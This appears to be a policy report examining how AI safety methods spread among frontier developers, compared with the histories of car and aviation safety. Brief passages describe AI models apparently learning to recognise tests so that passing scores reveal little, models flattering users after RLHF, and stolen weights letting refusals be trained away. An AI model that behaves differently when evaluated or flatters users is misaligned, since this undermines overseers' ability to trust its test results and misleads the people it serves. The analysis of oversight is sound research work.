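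Two of the longest lags are weak evidence of reluctance. Anthropic took 31 months to publish on RLHF, but it did not exist for at least the first 15. It also had no public chatbot until March 2023, so it had little reason to write a system card before then.

### Better products and lower costs

One explanation is that developers quickly adopt methods that improve their products. AI judges and DPO fit because both improve ordinary answers as well as safe ones. Sparse autoencoders also fit, since they do nothing for customers and no rival is known to rely on them. RLHF fits only after ChatGPT's success showed how much customers liked the result, so rivals seem to respond to benefits they have seen another developer gain.

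But three of the four methods that spread fastest do nothing for most customers. Few people choose a chatbot because of its maker's scaling policy or evaluators, and filters occasionally block harmless requests.

A second explanation is that methods spread faster when they take fewer resources to use. DPO, a less resource-intensive substitute for RLHF, reached a rival's released model in seven months, while RLHF took 42. Resources may not explain the whole gap, because DPO appeared after ChatGPT had made developers want such a method.

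Filters are the clearest exception. Anthropic's filter made its model noticeably more expensive to run, yet OpenAI had a comparable one within three months. The two companies had the same problem at the same time. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) reported in a November update to the *International AI Safety Report* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all recently strengthened their safeguards because their tests could not rule out that new models would help someone make a biological weapon. Rivals whose models become dangerous in the same year will look for the same remedy that year, whether or not they copy each other.

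Money is also not the only cost. Six visiting evaluators cost a frontier developer almost nothing in wages, but they see its secrets.

### Publication

Every lag in the table starts with a public description, so the table can't show whether publication speeds up the spread. Testing that would require a comparison with methods that developers kept secret, and outsiders can't date those.

Older studies of industry help a little. In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published a survey of 100 American firms, the first systematic study of how fast technological information leaks to rivals. Rivals generally knew about a firm's decision to develop something within 12 to 18 months, and knew in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year. The second period is no longer than the first, probably because it starts later, since a firm decides to develop a product well before the product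 exists.

*How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* used citations to track the spread of ideas between American companies, though a company can know about a method without using it. The most common delay before one firm cited another's work was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology, measured the same way at the same companies. Science from universities spread faster still. Companies publish their science more freely than their technology, so the difference fits the view that publication speeds the spread of ideas. Frontier developers look quick by comparison, with a median of five months for the eight methods that a rival adopted, but a first use should come sooner than a typical citation.

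Developers have since become more guarded. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced stricter vetting of its research, citing seven current and former scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). "Strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper should be published, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). More relevant to safety, researchers said DeepMind had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's models and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing.

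An embargo can slow a method's spread while making it appear faster. Suppose DeepMind finishes a method in January and publishes it in July, and a rival releases a model that uses it in October. The lag from publication is three months, but without the embargo the rival might have had the method by April.

The rules have not stopped DeepMind from publishing safety work, such as its January 2026 study of probes in Gemini. Companies have less reason to hide safety methods than ways of making models more capable. Still, the DeepMind safety researchers Finke knew seemed to find it harder than people elsewhere to get resources or permission to publish (*How much of AI labs' research is safety?*). Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had also sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control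 over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*).

Counting papers gives only a rough idea of how much each company shares. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a language model to classify 55,794 papers accepted at the three main machine-learning conferences from 2019 to 2026, and labelled 2,328 of them as safety research. Google DeepMind staff appeared on 107, OpenAI staff on 74 and Anthropic staff on 51. That ranking probably reflects where the companies publish more than how much they share, because the count leaves out reports and blog posts, and Anthropic puts much of its safety work on its own websites. Finke's analysis of company publications had a similar gap. It found that safety made up a falling share of Anthropic's output, but a reader then pointed out that it had missed the company's separate alignment blog.

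Most published safety research now comes from outside the safety organisations and funders that researchers tracked. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose text they could retrieve, only 150 had a link to any of these groups. A developer that wants to copy a safety method can therefore find plenty to read, but it can't find the practical knowledge of how rivals make such methods work at full scale.

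### People who change jobs

Staff take that practical knowledge with them when they change employers. A study by John Ioannidis of Stanford University, reported by China Science Daily in August 2026, found that only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had been lead or corresponding author on five or more papers. The study did not count blog posts, but it suggests that much of the company's knowledge is known only to its employees.

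Two well-documented moves took senior safety people from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024. Jan Leike resigned in May, saying publicly that safety had taken second place to products, and announced later that month that he was joining Anthropic to continue his alignment research. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had led the development of the reinforcement learning algorithm OpenAI used for RLHF, followed in August, saying he wanted to concentrate on alignment. He left Anthropic about six months later. Anthropic had already used RLHF for years, so neither man introduced it there. They could have brought judgement about which experiments fail and which results hold up in a real product, but no dated document would show that.

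Staff moves help explain how RLHF for language models reached its first adopters, but they don't explain the methods that spread fastest. There is no sign that OpenAI needed to hire anyone from Anthropic before writing a scaling policy or giving outside evaluators access.

Staff movement between companies is also lopsided. In *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, Nolan (2026) reported figures from Zeki Data, a British firm that uses public information to track 20,900 research and engineering staff at ten companies. In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 researchers and engineers for each one who left, OpenAI 5.7 and Meta 3. A quarter of those who left Google DeepMind in the past 12 months went to Anthropic. If know-how moves with people, Anthropic gains much more of it than it loses, and the company that originated the most methods in the table passes on the least through staff departures.

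Noncompete clauses also slow the spread of methods. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) described clauses that kept some departing DeepMind staff from joining rivals for months and put some senior researchers on paid leave for a year. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not enforce most such clauses.

Hiring could also spread methods if Amodei is right that recruits favor companies with good safety practices and so push rivals to copy them. Zeki's figures can't be used to test that, because they count moves and don't record reasons. Five current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan that colleagues had been leaving because of large cash offers, poor morale, frustration over Google's place in the race, and shares in companies about to go public. They didn't mention safety, but they were describing departures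 in general, and the few who care most about safety might well have given different reasons. Researchers could test the claim independently by asking recruits who had several offers what decided their choice, before the recruits knew which answer their new employer hoped for.

### Visibility and law

The fifth explanation is that companies adopt a safety method when outsiders can see that they lack it or when the law requires it. Scaling policies are the best example, because anyone can check whether a company has published one, governments asked for them, and laws now require them. xAI updated its policy two days before California's law took effect.

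Embedded evaluators also fit this pattern, although Amodei's pledge wasn't the only pressure on OpenAI. The company presented its programme as part of its agreement with the White House.

Visibility does not always make a safety method spread. Risk reports are public, and METR reviews them publicly, but no rival has started its own series. Visibility also doesn't seem to influence the companies furthest behind, since Mistral's lack of a framework and its poor grades are public too. The leaders respond more. OpenAI now has the Future of Life Institute's top grade for risk assessment, partly because it works with many outside testers. Embarrassment probably has the most effect on companies that compete to win over the same recruits, customers and officials.

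### What ten cases can't settle

Five of the ten methods are private techniques and five are public documents or arrangements. Two of the public ones are among the five fastest to spread and three are among the five slowest, which is about what chance would produce. If visibility mattered most, more of the public methods should be among the fastest.

With so few cases, an explanation could also fit by luck. If a feature has no influence on speed but happens to belong to five of the ten methods, there is about a 10% chance (26 in 252) that at least four of those five are among the five quickest. Someone who tries five such features, all unrelated to each other, has a 42% chance of finding at least one that fits this well.

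The features also occur together. When OpenAI wrote its first scaling policy, such a policy was cheap, public and easy to check, and the British government was recommending one. OpenAI might have written its policy even if any one of these had been missing.

Comparing how companies adopted a single method explains a little more. Every company had the same public access to the idea of a scaling policy, and writing one took about the same effort, yet the fastest adopter took three months and at least one company never adopted one. The variation must come from something about the companies, such as who their customers are, how close their models are to being dangerous, or what their leaders believe.

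### Promises and locks

Safety commitments spread more easily than the safeguards they promise. Protecting model weights from theft is one example. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its filters and train away its refusals, so a theft undoes most of the other methods in the table. Nearly every published scaling policy includes a commitment to protect weights, but Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that no frontier developer, itself included, was secure enough against the most capable attackers.

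The security of model weights is usually measured against a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. The report identified 38 distinct ways to steal weights and defined five security levels, as Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* summarises. Level 1 stops amateurs, and level 3 should stop criminal gangs and some insiders. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the first revision of a detailed standard for level 5, describes that level as security that could plausibly defeat a top-priority operation by the most capable states.

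On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that RAND had assessed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Anthropic objected that RAND had no access to its internal systems. That is a fair complaint about the precise rating, but Anthropic had itself stated in an August report that its safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers using new methods. The finding also agrees with other estimates. The speaker in the FAR.AI talk *Security* guessed that most frontier developers were between levels 2 and 3. *Closing the AI Security Gap* put them at roughly level 3, and described a reported breach in April 2026 in which outsiders used a contractor's access to reach and use Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, which is less serious than taking its weights.

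A developer has a selfish reason to prevent theft, since the weights are among its most valuable property. Even so, nearly everything that helps a method spread is missing:

- Customers don't notice better security, and staff notice mainly the inconvenience.
- It is expensive. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) reported that stronger protection could cost the companies dearly.
- Developers can't publish the details without helping attackers, so rivals have only general standards to copy.
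- Outsiders can't see who lacks it, and a company can't easily prove that it has it.

Much of the burden of tighter security is that it slows research. Suppose a company has a three-month lead, and isolating its computers and restricting its researchers' access slows its progress by 20%. Its lead shrinks by a fifth of a month every month and is gone after 15 months. A filter slightly slows a model's answers but doesn't slow research on the next model.

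Security at the top levels also takes years to build because it depends on data centres, hardware and staff vetting, whereas a company can write a policy in three months and revise it in an afternoon. Anthropic found it too hard to promise on its own that it would protect against states, so it made that protection a recommendation for the whole industry. Clauses that let a company relax its safeguards in response to competitors also spread easily. OpenAI added one six months after Anthropic widened its own.

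Anne Neuberger, a former American deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies could do much more and should be required to. A law would remove the disadvantage of moving first, at least among the companies it covered. It would need inspectors with access to the companies' systems, because outsiders could not otherwise tell which developers were following it.

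## What do cars and aircraft show about safety innovation under competition?

Long before AI developers existed, carmakers argued about whether only a law could make rivals pay for safety. Carmakers and airlines have competed for decades and their crashes can be counted, so their records show what became of safety methods long after the first rival copied or refused them.

### Ford sells safety

Interest in car seat belts grew out of research on plane crashes. In the early 1950s, researchers at Cornell University extended that research to cars. They found that being ejected from a car more than doubled the risk of significant injury, although many drivers thought ejection would save them. *Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a history written for the US Department of Transportation, reports that the two largest carmakers reacted differently. Ford's safety engineer, who had come from the aviation industry,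 persuaded his company to act. General Motors (GM), which sold about half of all American cars, played the findings down.

A GM engineer chaired the carmakers' committee on seat belts, which concluded in 1955 that they were "not essential for safe driving". Ford and Chrysler refused to accept the report, and the carmakers' trade association never published it. If the industry had taken a single position, it would have rejected seat belts.

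In September 1955 Ford introduced its 1956 models with stronger door latches and a steering wheel that gave way slowly in a crash. It offered seat belts and a padded dashboard at extra cost, and set aside a third of a $21.8 million advertising budget to promote safety. GM had said it would not offer belts, but by late autumn it had decided to sell them as an option. Chevrolet, GM's main brand, then pulled ahead of Ford. In late January Ford's managers ordered a return to advertising style and performance, and carmakers concluded that safety did not help sell cars.

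Ford's figures don't support that conclusion. Its sales fell 25.5% in 1956, but the industry's fell 26.6%, and Ford's share of new registrations rose from 27.6% to 28.4%. Buyers ordered belts on 11.2% of Ford's 1956 models (Ford put it at one buyer in seven) and padding on 45%. By comparison, only 4% had ordered power steering in its first year. Ford's suppliers, who had been making about 50 buckles a month, had to supply 1,000 a day.

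Nobody can tell how Ford would have done without the campaign, because GM had restyled its cars that year and Ford had hardly changed its own. Other evidence suggests that most drivers didn't want belts. Nash, a smaller carmaker, put them in 40,000 cars in 1949 and found a year later that only 1,000 had been used. According to the University of Illinois Archives' *The Greatest Show of Love* (2022), customers removed belts from their cars in large numbers. A minority of keen buyers is enough to make an option profitable, but it gives a company little reason to fit the feature to every car.

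GM's belts were also a poor copy. In 1956 Consumers Union, which tests products for the public, tested the crash strength of 39 brands of seat belt. Two-thirds failed, including belts that GM offered on Chevrolets and Pontiacs. A survey of which carmakers sold belts would have counted GM as an equal adopter.

### Volvo opens its patent

Volvo hired the engineer Nils Bohlin in 1958 from the aircraft maker Saab, where he had worked on ejection seats. At Volvo he designed a three-point seat belt that combined a lap strap with a diagonal chest strap, both anchored low beside the seat, so that the force of a crash fell on the pelvis and ribs. A driver could fasten it with one hand. By Volvo Cars' own account, an earlier three-point belt existed, but Bohlin's stayed in position under load. Volvo fitted it as standard in the Nordic countries from 1959 and in the United States from 1963.

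Volvo let other carmakers use its patent on the three-point seat belt. Truth or Fiction, a fact-checking site, quotes a *Car and Driver* article saying that Volvo would not charge royalties. Kenneth Arrow described the problem of who will pay for an invention that everyone can copy. That problem did not stop Volvo, perhaps because a reputation for safety was worth more to it than licence fees.

Free access to Volvo's belt did not spread it quickly everywhere. *The life-saver that was only slowly accepted*, from the German patent office (DPMA), reports that more than three-quarters of new cars in Sweden had belts by 1961, though it dates Volvo's launch a year earlier than Volvo does. American regulators required shoulder belts in the front seats of new cars from 1968. Germany required belts only from 1974, 15 years after Volvo's launch.

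Many people also didn't wear the belts in their cars. Germany made wearing them compulsory in 1976, but only about 60% of people complied until the government introduced a fine of 40 marks in 1984. The rate then rose to over 90%. This is a reason to doubt Ronan's estimate that 200,000 Americans died because of the delay after Ford's campaign. The estimate multiplies Ford's figure of 20,000 lives a year by ten, but that figure assumed that belts would be in general use.

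### Airbags change sides

GM pioneered airbags. In 1973 it built about 1,000 Chevrolets with them for a trial with fleet customers, and from 1974 to 1976 it sold airbags as an option on some larger cars. It had planned for about 100,000 a year but stopped after selling about 10,000 in total. Ford had championed safety in 1956, but in April 1971 its chairman, Henry Ford II, and its president, Lee Iacocca, went to the White House to lobby President Nixon against the planned airbag rules.

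The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), then spent more than a decade proposing, delaying and withdrawing requirements. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that the agency had not justified its latest withdrawal, and in 1984 the government ordered carmakers to phase in automatic protection from the 1987 model year, using either airbags or belts that fastened themselves. In 1988 Chrysler, which Iacocca now ran, began to make driver airbags standard and advertised them heavily. In 1991 Congress passed a law requiring front airbags in all new cars from September 1997, 23 years after GM first offered them to the public.

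Early airbags also killed more than 290 people in low-speed crashes between 1990 and 2008, many of them children. Designers had made them inflate hard enough to stop an unbelted adult man, partly because the federal test used an unbelted dummy of that size. Regulators allowed gentler airbags from 1997. A requirement spreads a method's flaws along with its benefits, as imitation did when AI developers copied RLHF and, with it, the tendency of models to flatter users.

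### Stability control and crash ratings

Electronic stability control brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. Mercedes-Benz introduced it in 1995 with its supplier Bosch. Two years later, testers from a Swedish magazine rolled a new Mercedes A-Class in a swerve meant to simulate avoiding a moose. Mercedes then made stability control standard on the car. Bosch could sell the system to other carmakers, so rivals didn't have to invent their own.

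By the 2004 model year, electronic stability control was standard on 23% of American models and optional on another 14%, according to the Highway Loss Data Institute's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024). Car insurers fund the institute. Suppliers and customers had started the feature's spread, but it took a US law to put it on all new light vehicles, from September 2011.

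HLDI's sister organisation, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), crashes cars and publishes ratings, and carmakers respond to these quickly. In 2024 IIHS introduced a harder test of automatic braking, which no law required vehicles to pass. It used higher speeds and included a motorcycle and a lorry trailer among the targets. IIHS's *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention* (2025) reports that only three of the first ten small SUVs did well that April, but 22 of the latest 30 vehicles had done so by the following February. The two groups contained different vehicles, so part of the change may come from which ones IIHS tested.

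The government's five-star ratings have changed more slowly. NHTSA planned to add features such as pedestrian braking, but postponed the change to the 2027 model year after a group representing most large carmakers complained that the agency had not published its test procedures, according to Claims Journal's *NHTSA Agrees to Industry Request to Delay New Car Rating Updates* (2025). IIHS didn't need carmakers' consent, and the insurers who fund it save money when cars crash less.

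### Twenty carmakers make a promise

In 2016 IIHS and NHTSA persuaded 20 carmakers to promise automatic emergency braking on at least 95% of their new American vehicles. The deadline was August 2023 for vehicles up to 8,500 pounds and 2026 for all those up to 10,000 pounds. Every company kept the promise. Stellantis was the last to meet the final target, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2 December 2026).

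The slowest automakers met their pledge to fit automatic emergency braking only near the deadline. Ten of the 20 had met the target by August 2020, but five still fitted the brakes to fewer than half of their vehicles, according to IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020). Stellantis went from 43% in 2021 to over 95% a year later, according to IIHS's *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal* (2022). IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023) reports that GM, Jaguar Land Rover, Maserati and Porsche were all between 70% and 75% in 2022 and reached at least 96% in the final year. The deadline seems to have influenced these companies more than the example of Mercedes-Benz and Tesla, which had met the target in 2018.

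AI developers did worse than the carmakers at keeping their pledge, which they made at Seoul and which concerned safety frameworks. The carmakers' pledge was easier to enforce because it set a numerical target and a deadline, and an outside body published a count every year.

It was also undemanding. A system could qualify by slowing a car from 25 mph to 15 mph in a test. The carmakers could also leave out many of their heaviest vehicles, because the 95% target applied to the whole fleet. A company that built 960,000 light vehicles with the brakes and 40,000 heavy ones without would reach 96%. In 2023 GM had the brakes on only 6% of its heavier vehicles but already met the combined target.

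In May 2024 NHTSA issued a much stricter rule requiring cars, by September 2029, to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and to detect pedestrians in the dark. NHTSA estimated that this would save at least 360 lives a year. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), the carmakers' trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, asked for changes, got few, and sued in January 2025, and the court put the case on hold while the new administration reviewed the rule.

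On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline to September 2031, according to its *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. The proposal is open for public comment. NHTSA's early tests of 2025 models found that current systems struggle at high speed and in poor light, and the agency is also asking for evidence on cars that brake for no reason. A safety group quoted by Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, called the delay unnecessary. Carmakers had met an earlier standard they agreed to, but they went to court over this one, which they had not chosen.

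### From the showroom to the road

A new safety feature protects few people at first, because drivers keep their cars for a long time. The average American passenger vehicle is 12.8 years old, according to the National Safety Council.

| Feature | First offered to American buyers | Required on all new cars | Share of registered vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front airbags | 1974 | 1997 | About 87% in 2010 |
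| Stability control | Model year 1995 | 2011 | 95% expected in 2034 |
| Automatic emergency braking | Model year 2006 | 2029 (2031 proposed) | 28% in 2023, 95% expected in 2045 |

The airbag share comes from Safety+Health's *Safety technologies take about three decades to implement*, and the others come from HLDI. Stability control and automatic braking should each take 39 years to reach 95% of vehicles. Automotive Fleet reported earlier HLDI estimates of 31 years for side airbags and antilock brakes. A law speeds this up only to a limited extent because it applies only to new cars. HLDI (2015) estimated that requiring some features on 2016 models would bring the date forward by up to six years.

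When an AI developer runs a chatbot on its own computers, it can add a filter and protect every user the same day. The time a developer takes to adopt a method therefore matters more in AI than in cars, where most of the delay comes from waiting for old cars to be replaced. Open-weight models are more like old cars, because people can keep using a copy that lacks the latest safeguards.

### How airlines learned from each other

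On 1 December 1974 a TWA jet approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly done the same thing on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn TWA's.

This led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976. Pilots, controllers and others send confidential accounts of mistakes and near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names and shares the lessons with the whole industry. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can punish them, generally waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation. University of North Dakota's *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (2025) notes that people might otherwise hesitate to report problems. Staff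 at AI developers have no comparable channel that reaches every rival.

The same crash sped up the spread of ground-proximity warning systems, which use a plane's height above the ground and its rate of descent to warn pilots that they are about to crash into it. Don Bateman, an engineer at an equipment supplier, had developed the system over the previous few years. By the end of December 1974, the FAA had ordered airlines to install it on large jets within about a year. Bateman's team later added a map of the world's terrain so that the system could detect high ground ahead of the plane. That version entered service in 1996, soon after an American Airlines jet hit a mountain in Colombia, and the FAA required it on all airliners by 2005.

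Crew training took longer. On 28 December 1978 a United jet circled near Portland, Oregon, while its captain dealt with a landing-gear fault. His crew knew that fuel was low but didn't warn him forcefully enough. The plane ran out of fuel and crashed in a suburb, killing ten people. Accident investigators recommended that airlines teach captains to listen and junior crew to speak up. NASA held a workshop for airlines on such training in 1979, and in 1981 United started the first comprehensive American programme of what became known as crew resource management. United was not the only inventor, since KLM, the Dutch airline, had begun its own work on human factors after its part in the Tenerife collision of 1977.

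Some pilots mocked United's new training courses as charm school, but other airlines adopted them over the following years. In 1989 a United crew landed at Sioux City, Iowa, in a jet that had lost all its normal flight controls. Of the 296 people on board, 184 survived, and the captain gave much of the credit to the training. The FAA made such training compulsory for airline pilots from 1998, 17 years after United began, although every airline could see what United was doing and none had a commercial reason to keep it secret.

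### Measuring the result

After two large crashes in 1996, a White House commission called for cutting the fatal accident rate by 80% within ten years. Airlines, manufacturers, unions and the FAA formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team to pursue that goal. The team studied past accidents and worked out which changes would have prevented the most deaths, and its members made those changes voluntarily.

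One standard measure of fatality risk is the number of full planeloads of people killed per flight. If ten million flights include one crash that kills everyone on board and another that kills half, the risk is 1.5 ÷ 10 million, or 0.15 per million flights. By the FAA's figures, fatality risk on American commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team can't claim credit for the whole fall, because new aircraft and new rules also contributed, and fatal crashes are so rare that a few can change the figure a great deal.

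A passenger's risk of dying on an American airline is less than 1 in 98 million, according to the University of North Dakota article. Even so, collecting warnings doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on them. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators then found that helicopters and airliners had come close to each other there more than 15,000 times in about three years.

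### Money and the 737 MAX

In a 1990 study of 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986, the economist Nancy Rose found that airlines with lower profits tended to have more accidents afterwards, especially among smaller carriers. That fits the version of the Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model in which weak teams take the biggest risks. But competition didn't make the whole industry more dangerous. Accident rates kept falling after the United States began letting airlines set their own fares and routes in 1978. A regulator still decided how airlines had to maintain and fly their planes, so the new rivalry was mostly about price.

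Boeing's 737 MAX shows how rivalry can compromise safety even under such a regulator. In December 2010 Airbus announced a version of its A320 with engines that burned much less fuel. Boeing was considering an entirely new aircraft, but in July 2011 American Airlines, one of its most loyal customers, agreed to buy 260 Airbus jets. Within weeks Boeing committed instead to putting new engines on the 737, a 1960s design.

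The 737 MAX's larger engines sat further forward, which could push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to push it back down, and let the software act on a single sensor's reading. Airlines made this worse because they wanted to avoid paying for simulator training, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if its pilots needed any. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees and did not fully understand how powerful the software had become.

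Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX's flight-control software, on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX, the FAA among the last, and it stayed out of service in the United States for 20 months. In September 2020 a House of Representatives committee listed pressure to compete with Airbus among the main causes of the crashes.

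Airbus and Boeing competed for the same customers, so competition alone doesn't explain the 737 MAX crashes. The danger arose because Boeing was behind, had promised to catch up cheaply, and could largely check its own work.

### How well does the comparison fit AI?

*The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (Hunt, 2020) examined whether competition was pushing aviation companies to rush AI into aircraft, and found that they were cautious. According to Gupta's *Research summary* (2020), the industry applied AI first where a failure would not be critical. Several features of aviation probably explain more of this caution than competition does, although competition could in theory have produced it if airlines and manufacturers feared losing customers after a crash.

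Aircraft crashes are hard to hide because they kill people in one place, and investigators recover recordings and publish the cause. In 1988 the economists Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman found that a serious crash cost an airline's shareholders about 1% of their investment on average, and that passengers mostly kept flying with it. Investigators and regulators, more than customers, turned crashes into changes that every airline had to make. By contrast, harm from AI can be spread across many users, or happen inside a company that has no duty to tell its rivals.

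Aviation and the car industry also have mature ways to measure safety. A crash test destroys one car and gives much the same result each time. Rare AI failures are much harder to measure. To show with 95% confidence that its model causes a disaster in fewer than one task in a million, a developer would need to run about three million tasks without a failure. A model with a failure rate of one in a million would still have a 5% chance of getting through them all (0.999999 to the power of 3,000,000 is about 0.05). The tests would also have to resemble real use closely enough that the model behaved the same way in both.

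In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its diesel cars contained software that detected official emissions tests and cut pollution during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, whereas AI models seem to learn to recognise tests during training. In both cases, a regulator can learn little from a passing score. Researchers caught Volkswagen by measuring its cars' emissions on ordinary roads, and the closest equivalent for AI is monitoring a model in real use.

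Losses in cars and aviation are also small enough to insure. Insurers pay for the damage from crashes, so they fund IIHS to find out which cars perform better in them. AI has no established counterpart, since the bodies that grade developers mostly rely on donations or sell services to the industry. No insurer could cover the catastrophes that scaling policies are meant to prevent.

The largest difference between aviation and AI may be the regulator. An airliner can't carry passengers until the FAA certifies it, and the FAA can ground it afterwards. The 737 MAX showed the danger of relying on a manufacturer's own checks, but the system usually works. No American agency had such power over AI models by December 2026, so a developer could release an unsafe model without passing even a weakened inspection.

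Rivalry still led carmakers to show that new safety features were practical, which regulators couldn't do themselves. American regulators required three-point belts, airbags and stability control only after at least one carmaker had shown this by selling them. The rule that has stalled, on automatic braking, requires performance that carmakers don't yet achieve consistently. A law requiring AI developers to protect their model weights against the most capable states might stall too, because no developer has yet shown that this can be done.

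## Would a single developer have missed these methods?

Nobody can rerun the last ten years of AI with one developer, so any answer is a judgement about what would have happened, and it depends on what we imagine changing. Suppose that since 2017 a single company had employed all the researchers and spent all the money that the frontier developers have shared between them, while universities, nonprofits and governments carried on as they did. This assumption favours the single developer, since a smaller company would have done less.

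A single developer could miss a safety method in three ways. Perhaps nobody ever finds it. Perhaps the company finds it later than rival developers actually did, and people suffer any harm that occurs in the meantime. Or perhaps somebody finds it, possibly at a university, and the company doesn't use it. Outside researchers can discover methods that would otherwise go unfound, but they can't make a company adopt them.

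Five questions help to tell these outcomes apart:

1. Did others find the method independently at about the same time? If so, the idea was within many people's reach, and a single developer would probably have found it too.
2. Did the rivals' inventors once share an employer? If so, what looks like two discoveries may be one, and the same people might have made it without ever parting.
3. Did the method come from outside the companies? If so, it would have existed however many developers there were.
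4. Would a sole developer have had reason to pay for it? If not, the company might have found it late or left it unused.
5. Did its use depend on a rival's example? If so, a sole developer might have known about the method and done nothing.

### How often do people make the same discovery?

Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan both patented lightbulbs in 1880, and Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce both patented integrated circuits in 1959. According to the blog (Roughly) Daily (2025), two researchers had listed 150 such multiple discoveries by 1922, and the sociologist Robert Merton later counted more than 250. In *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (1961), Merton hypothesized that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a University of Turku page). On this view, discoveries made by only one person are the ones that need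 a special explanation. Merton (1963) found that historians, lawyers, engineers, Marxists and anti-Marxists had all independently made the same observation before him.

A long list of examples doesn't show how common multiple discovery is. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews attempts to measure the rate and concludes that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be big, but less common for the rest. Someone else should therefore find a safety method with obvious value even if its inventor doesn't, but others might miss an odd one. The MIT Press Reader's *Is Discovery Inevitable or Serendipitous?* objects to the idea that discoveries are inevitable, because a chain of lucky events looks like destiny once it has succeeded. It adds that unknown scientists often see further than famous ones, whose knowledge keeps them in established habits.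 If that is right, a dominant developer is badly placed to find unusual methods, however many people it employs.

Publication also hides cases where several teams would have found the same method. Suppose three teams are on course to find it in January, June and December, and the January team publishes at once. The other two stop and cite the paper, so the record shows one discoverer. Without the January team, the method would have arrived only five months later. The lack of a second discoverer is therefore weak evidence that nobody else would have found a method.

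### Human feedback and the argument over who else would have done it

In January 2023 Paul Christiano, who had led much of OpenAI's early work on RLHF, defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* against the charge that it had sped up dangerous AI. He argued in part that others would have developed RLHF anyway. He thought that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have developed it or something equally good. If the world had gone without RLHF, Christiano expected that it would have been because cruder methods worked just as well, not because nobody had tried.

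Christiano's main critic was Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI risk. Habryka pointed out that no other lab focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, except Anthropic, which he discounted because so many of its staff came from OpenAI. He put that period at a year and a half, but it was nearer two and a half years, which makes his point stronger. He didn't accept Schulman as an independent case either, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have dropped the work if somebody had argued forcefully that it would mainly help sell AI. Habryka wanted to see RLHF teams in organisations with no connection to Christiano.

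The companies' record supports Habryka, because no company that hadn't helped to invent RLHF was using it. DeepMind used it for Sparrow but had helped to invent it, and the 2022 chatbots from Google and Meta did not use it. Outside the companies, Christiano has the better case. Academics had trained machines on people's comparisons for years, and Florian Böhm's group did so with summaries independently of OpenAI. A former member of the MIT Media Lab mentions in *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF* that old labmates had worked with "a similar RLHF setup".

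Two OpenAI models offer a rough test of how much a company would have lost by using a simpler method than RLHF. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the answers that people had rated highest, and text-davinci-003 with full RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement, although another commenter found ChatGPT, which came out within days of text-davinci-003, much better at conversation than text-davinci-002. OpenAI may have changed other things between the two models, so the difference may not be due to RLHF alone. Both models also learned from human ratings, so the comparison shows only what RLHF adds to a simpler way of using those ratings.

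Habryka later cited Microsoft's hostile Bing chatbot as an example of what happens without RLHF. Another participant replied that Microsoft had trained it badly. The participant said that Bing's chatbot kept repeating itself, while LaMDA and text-davinci-002 did not, even though they also lacked RLHF.

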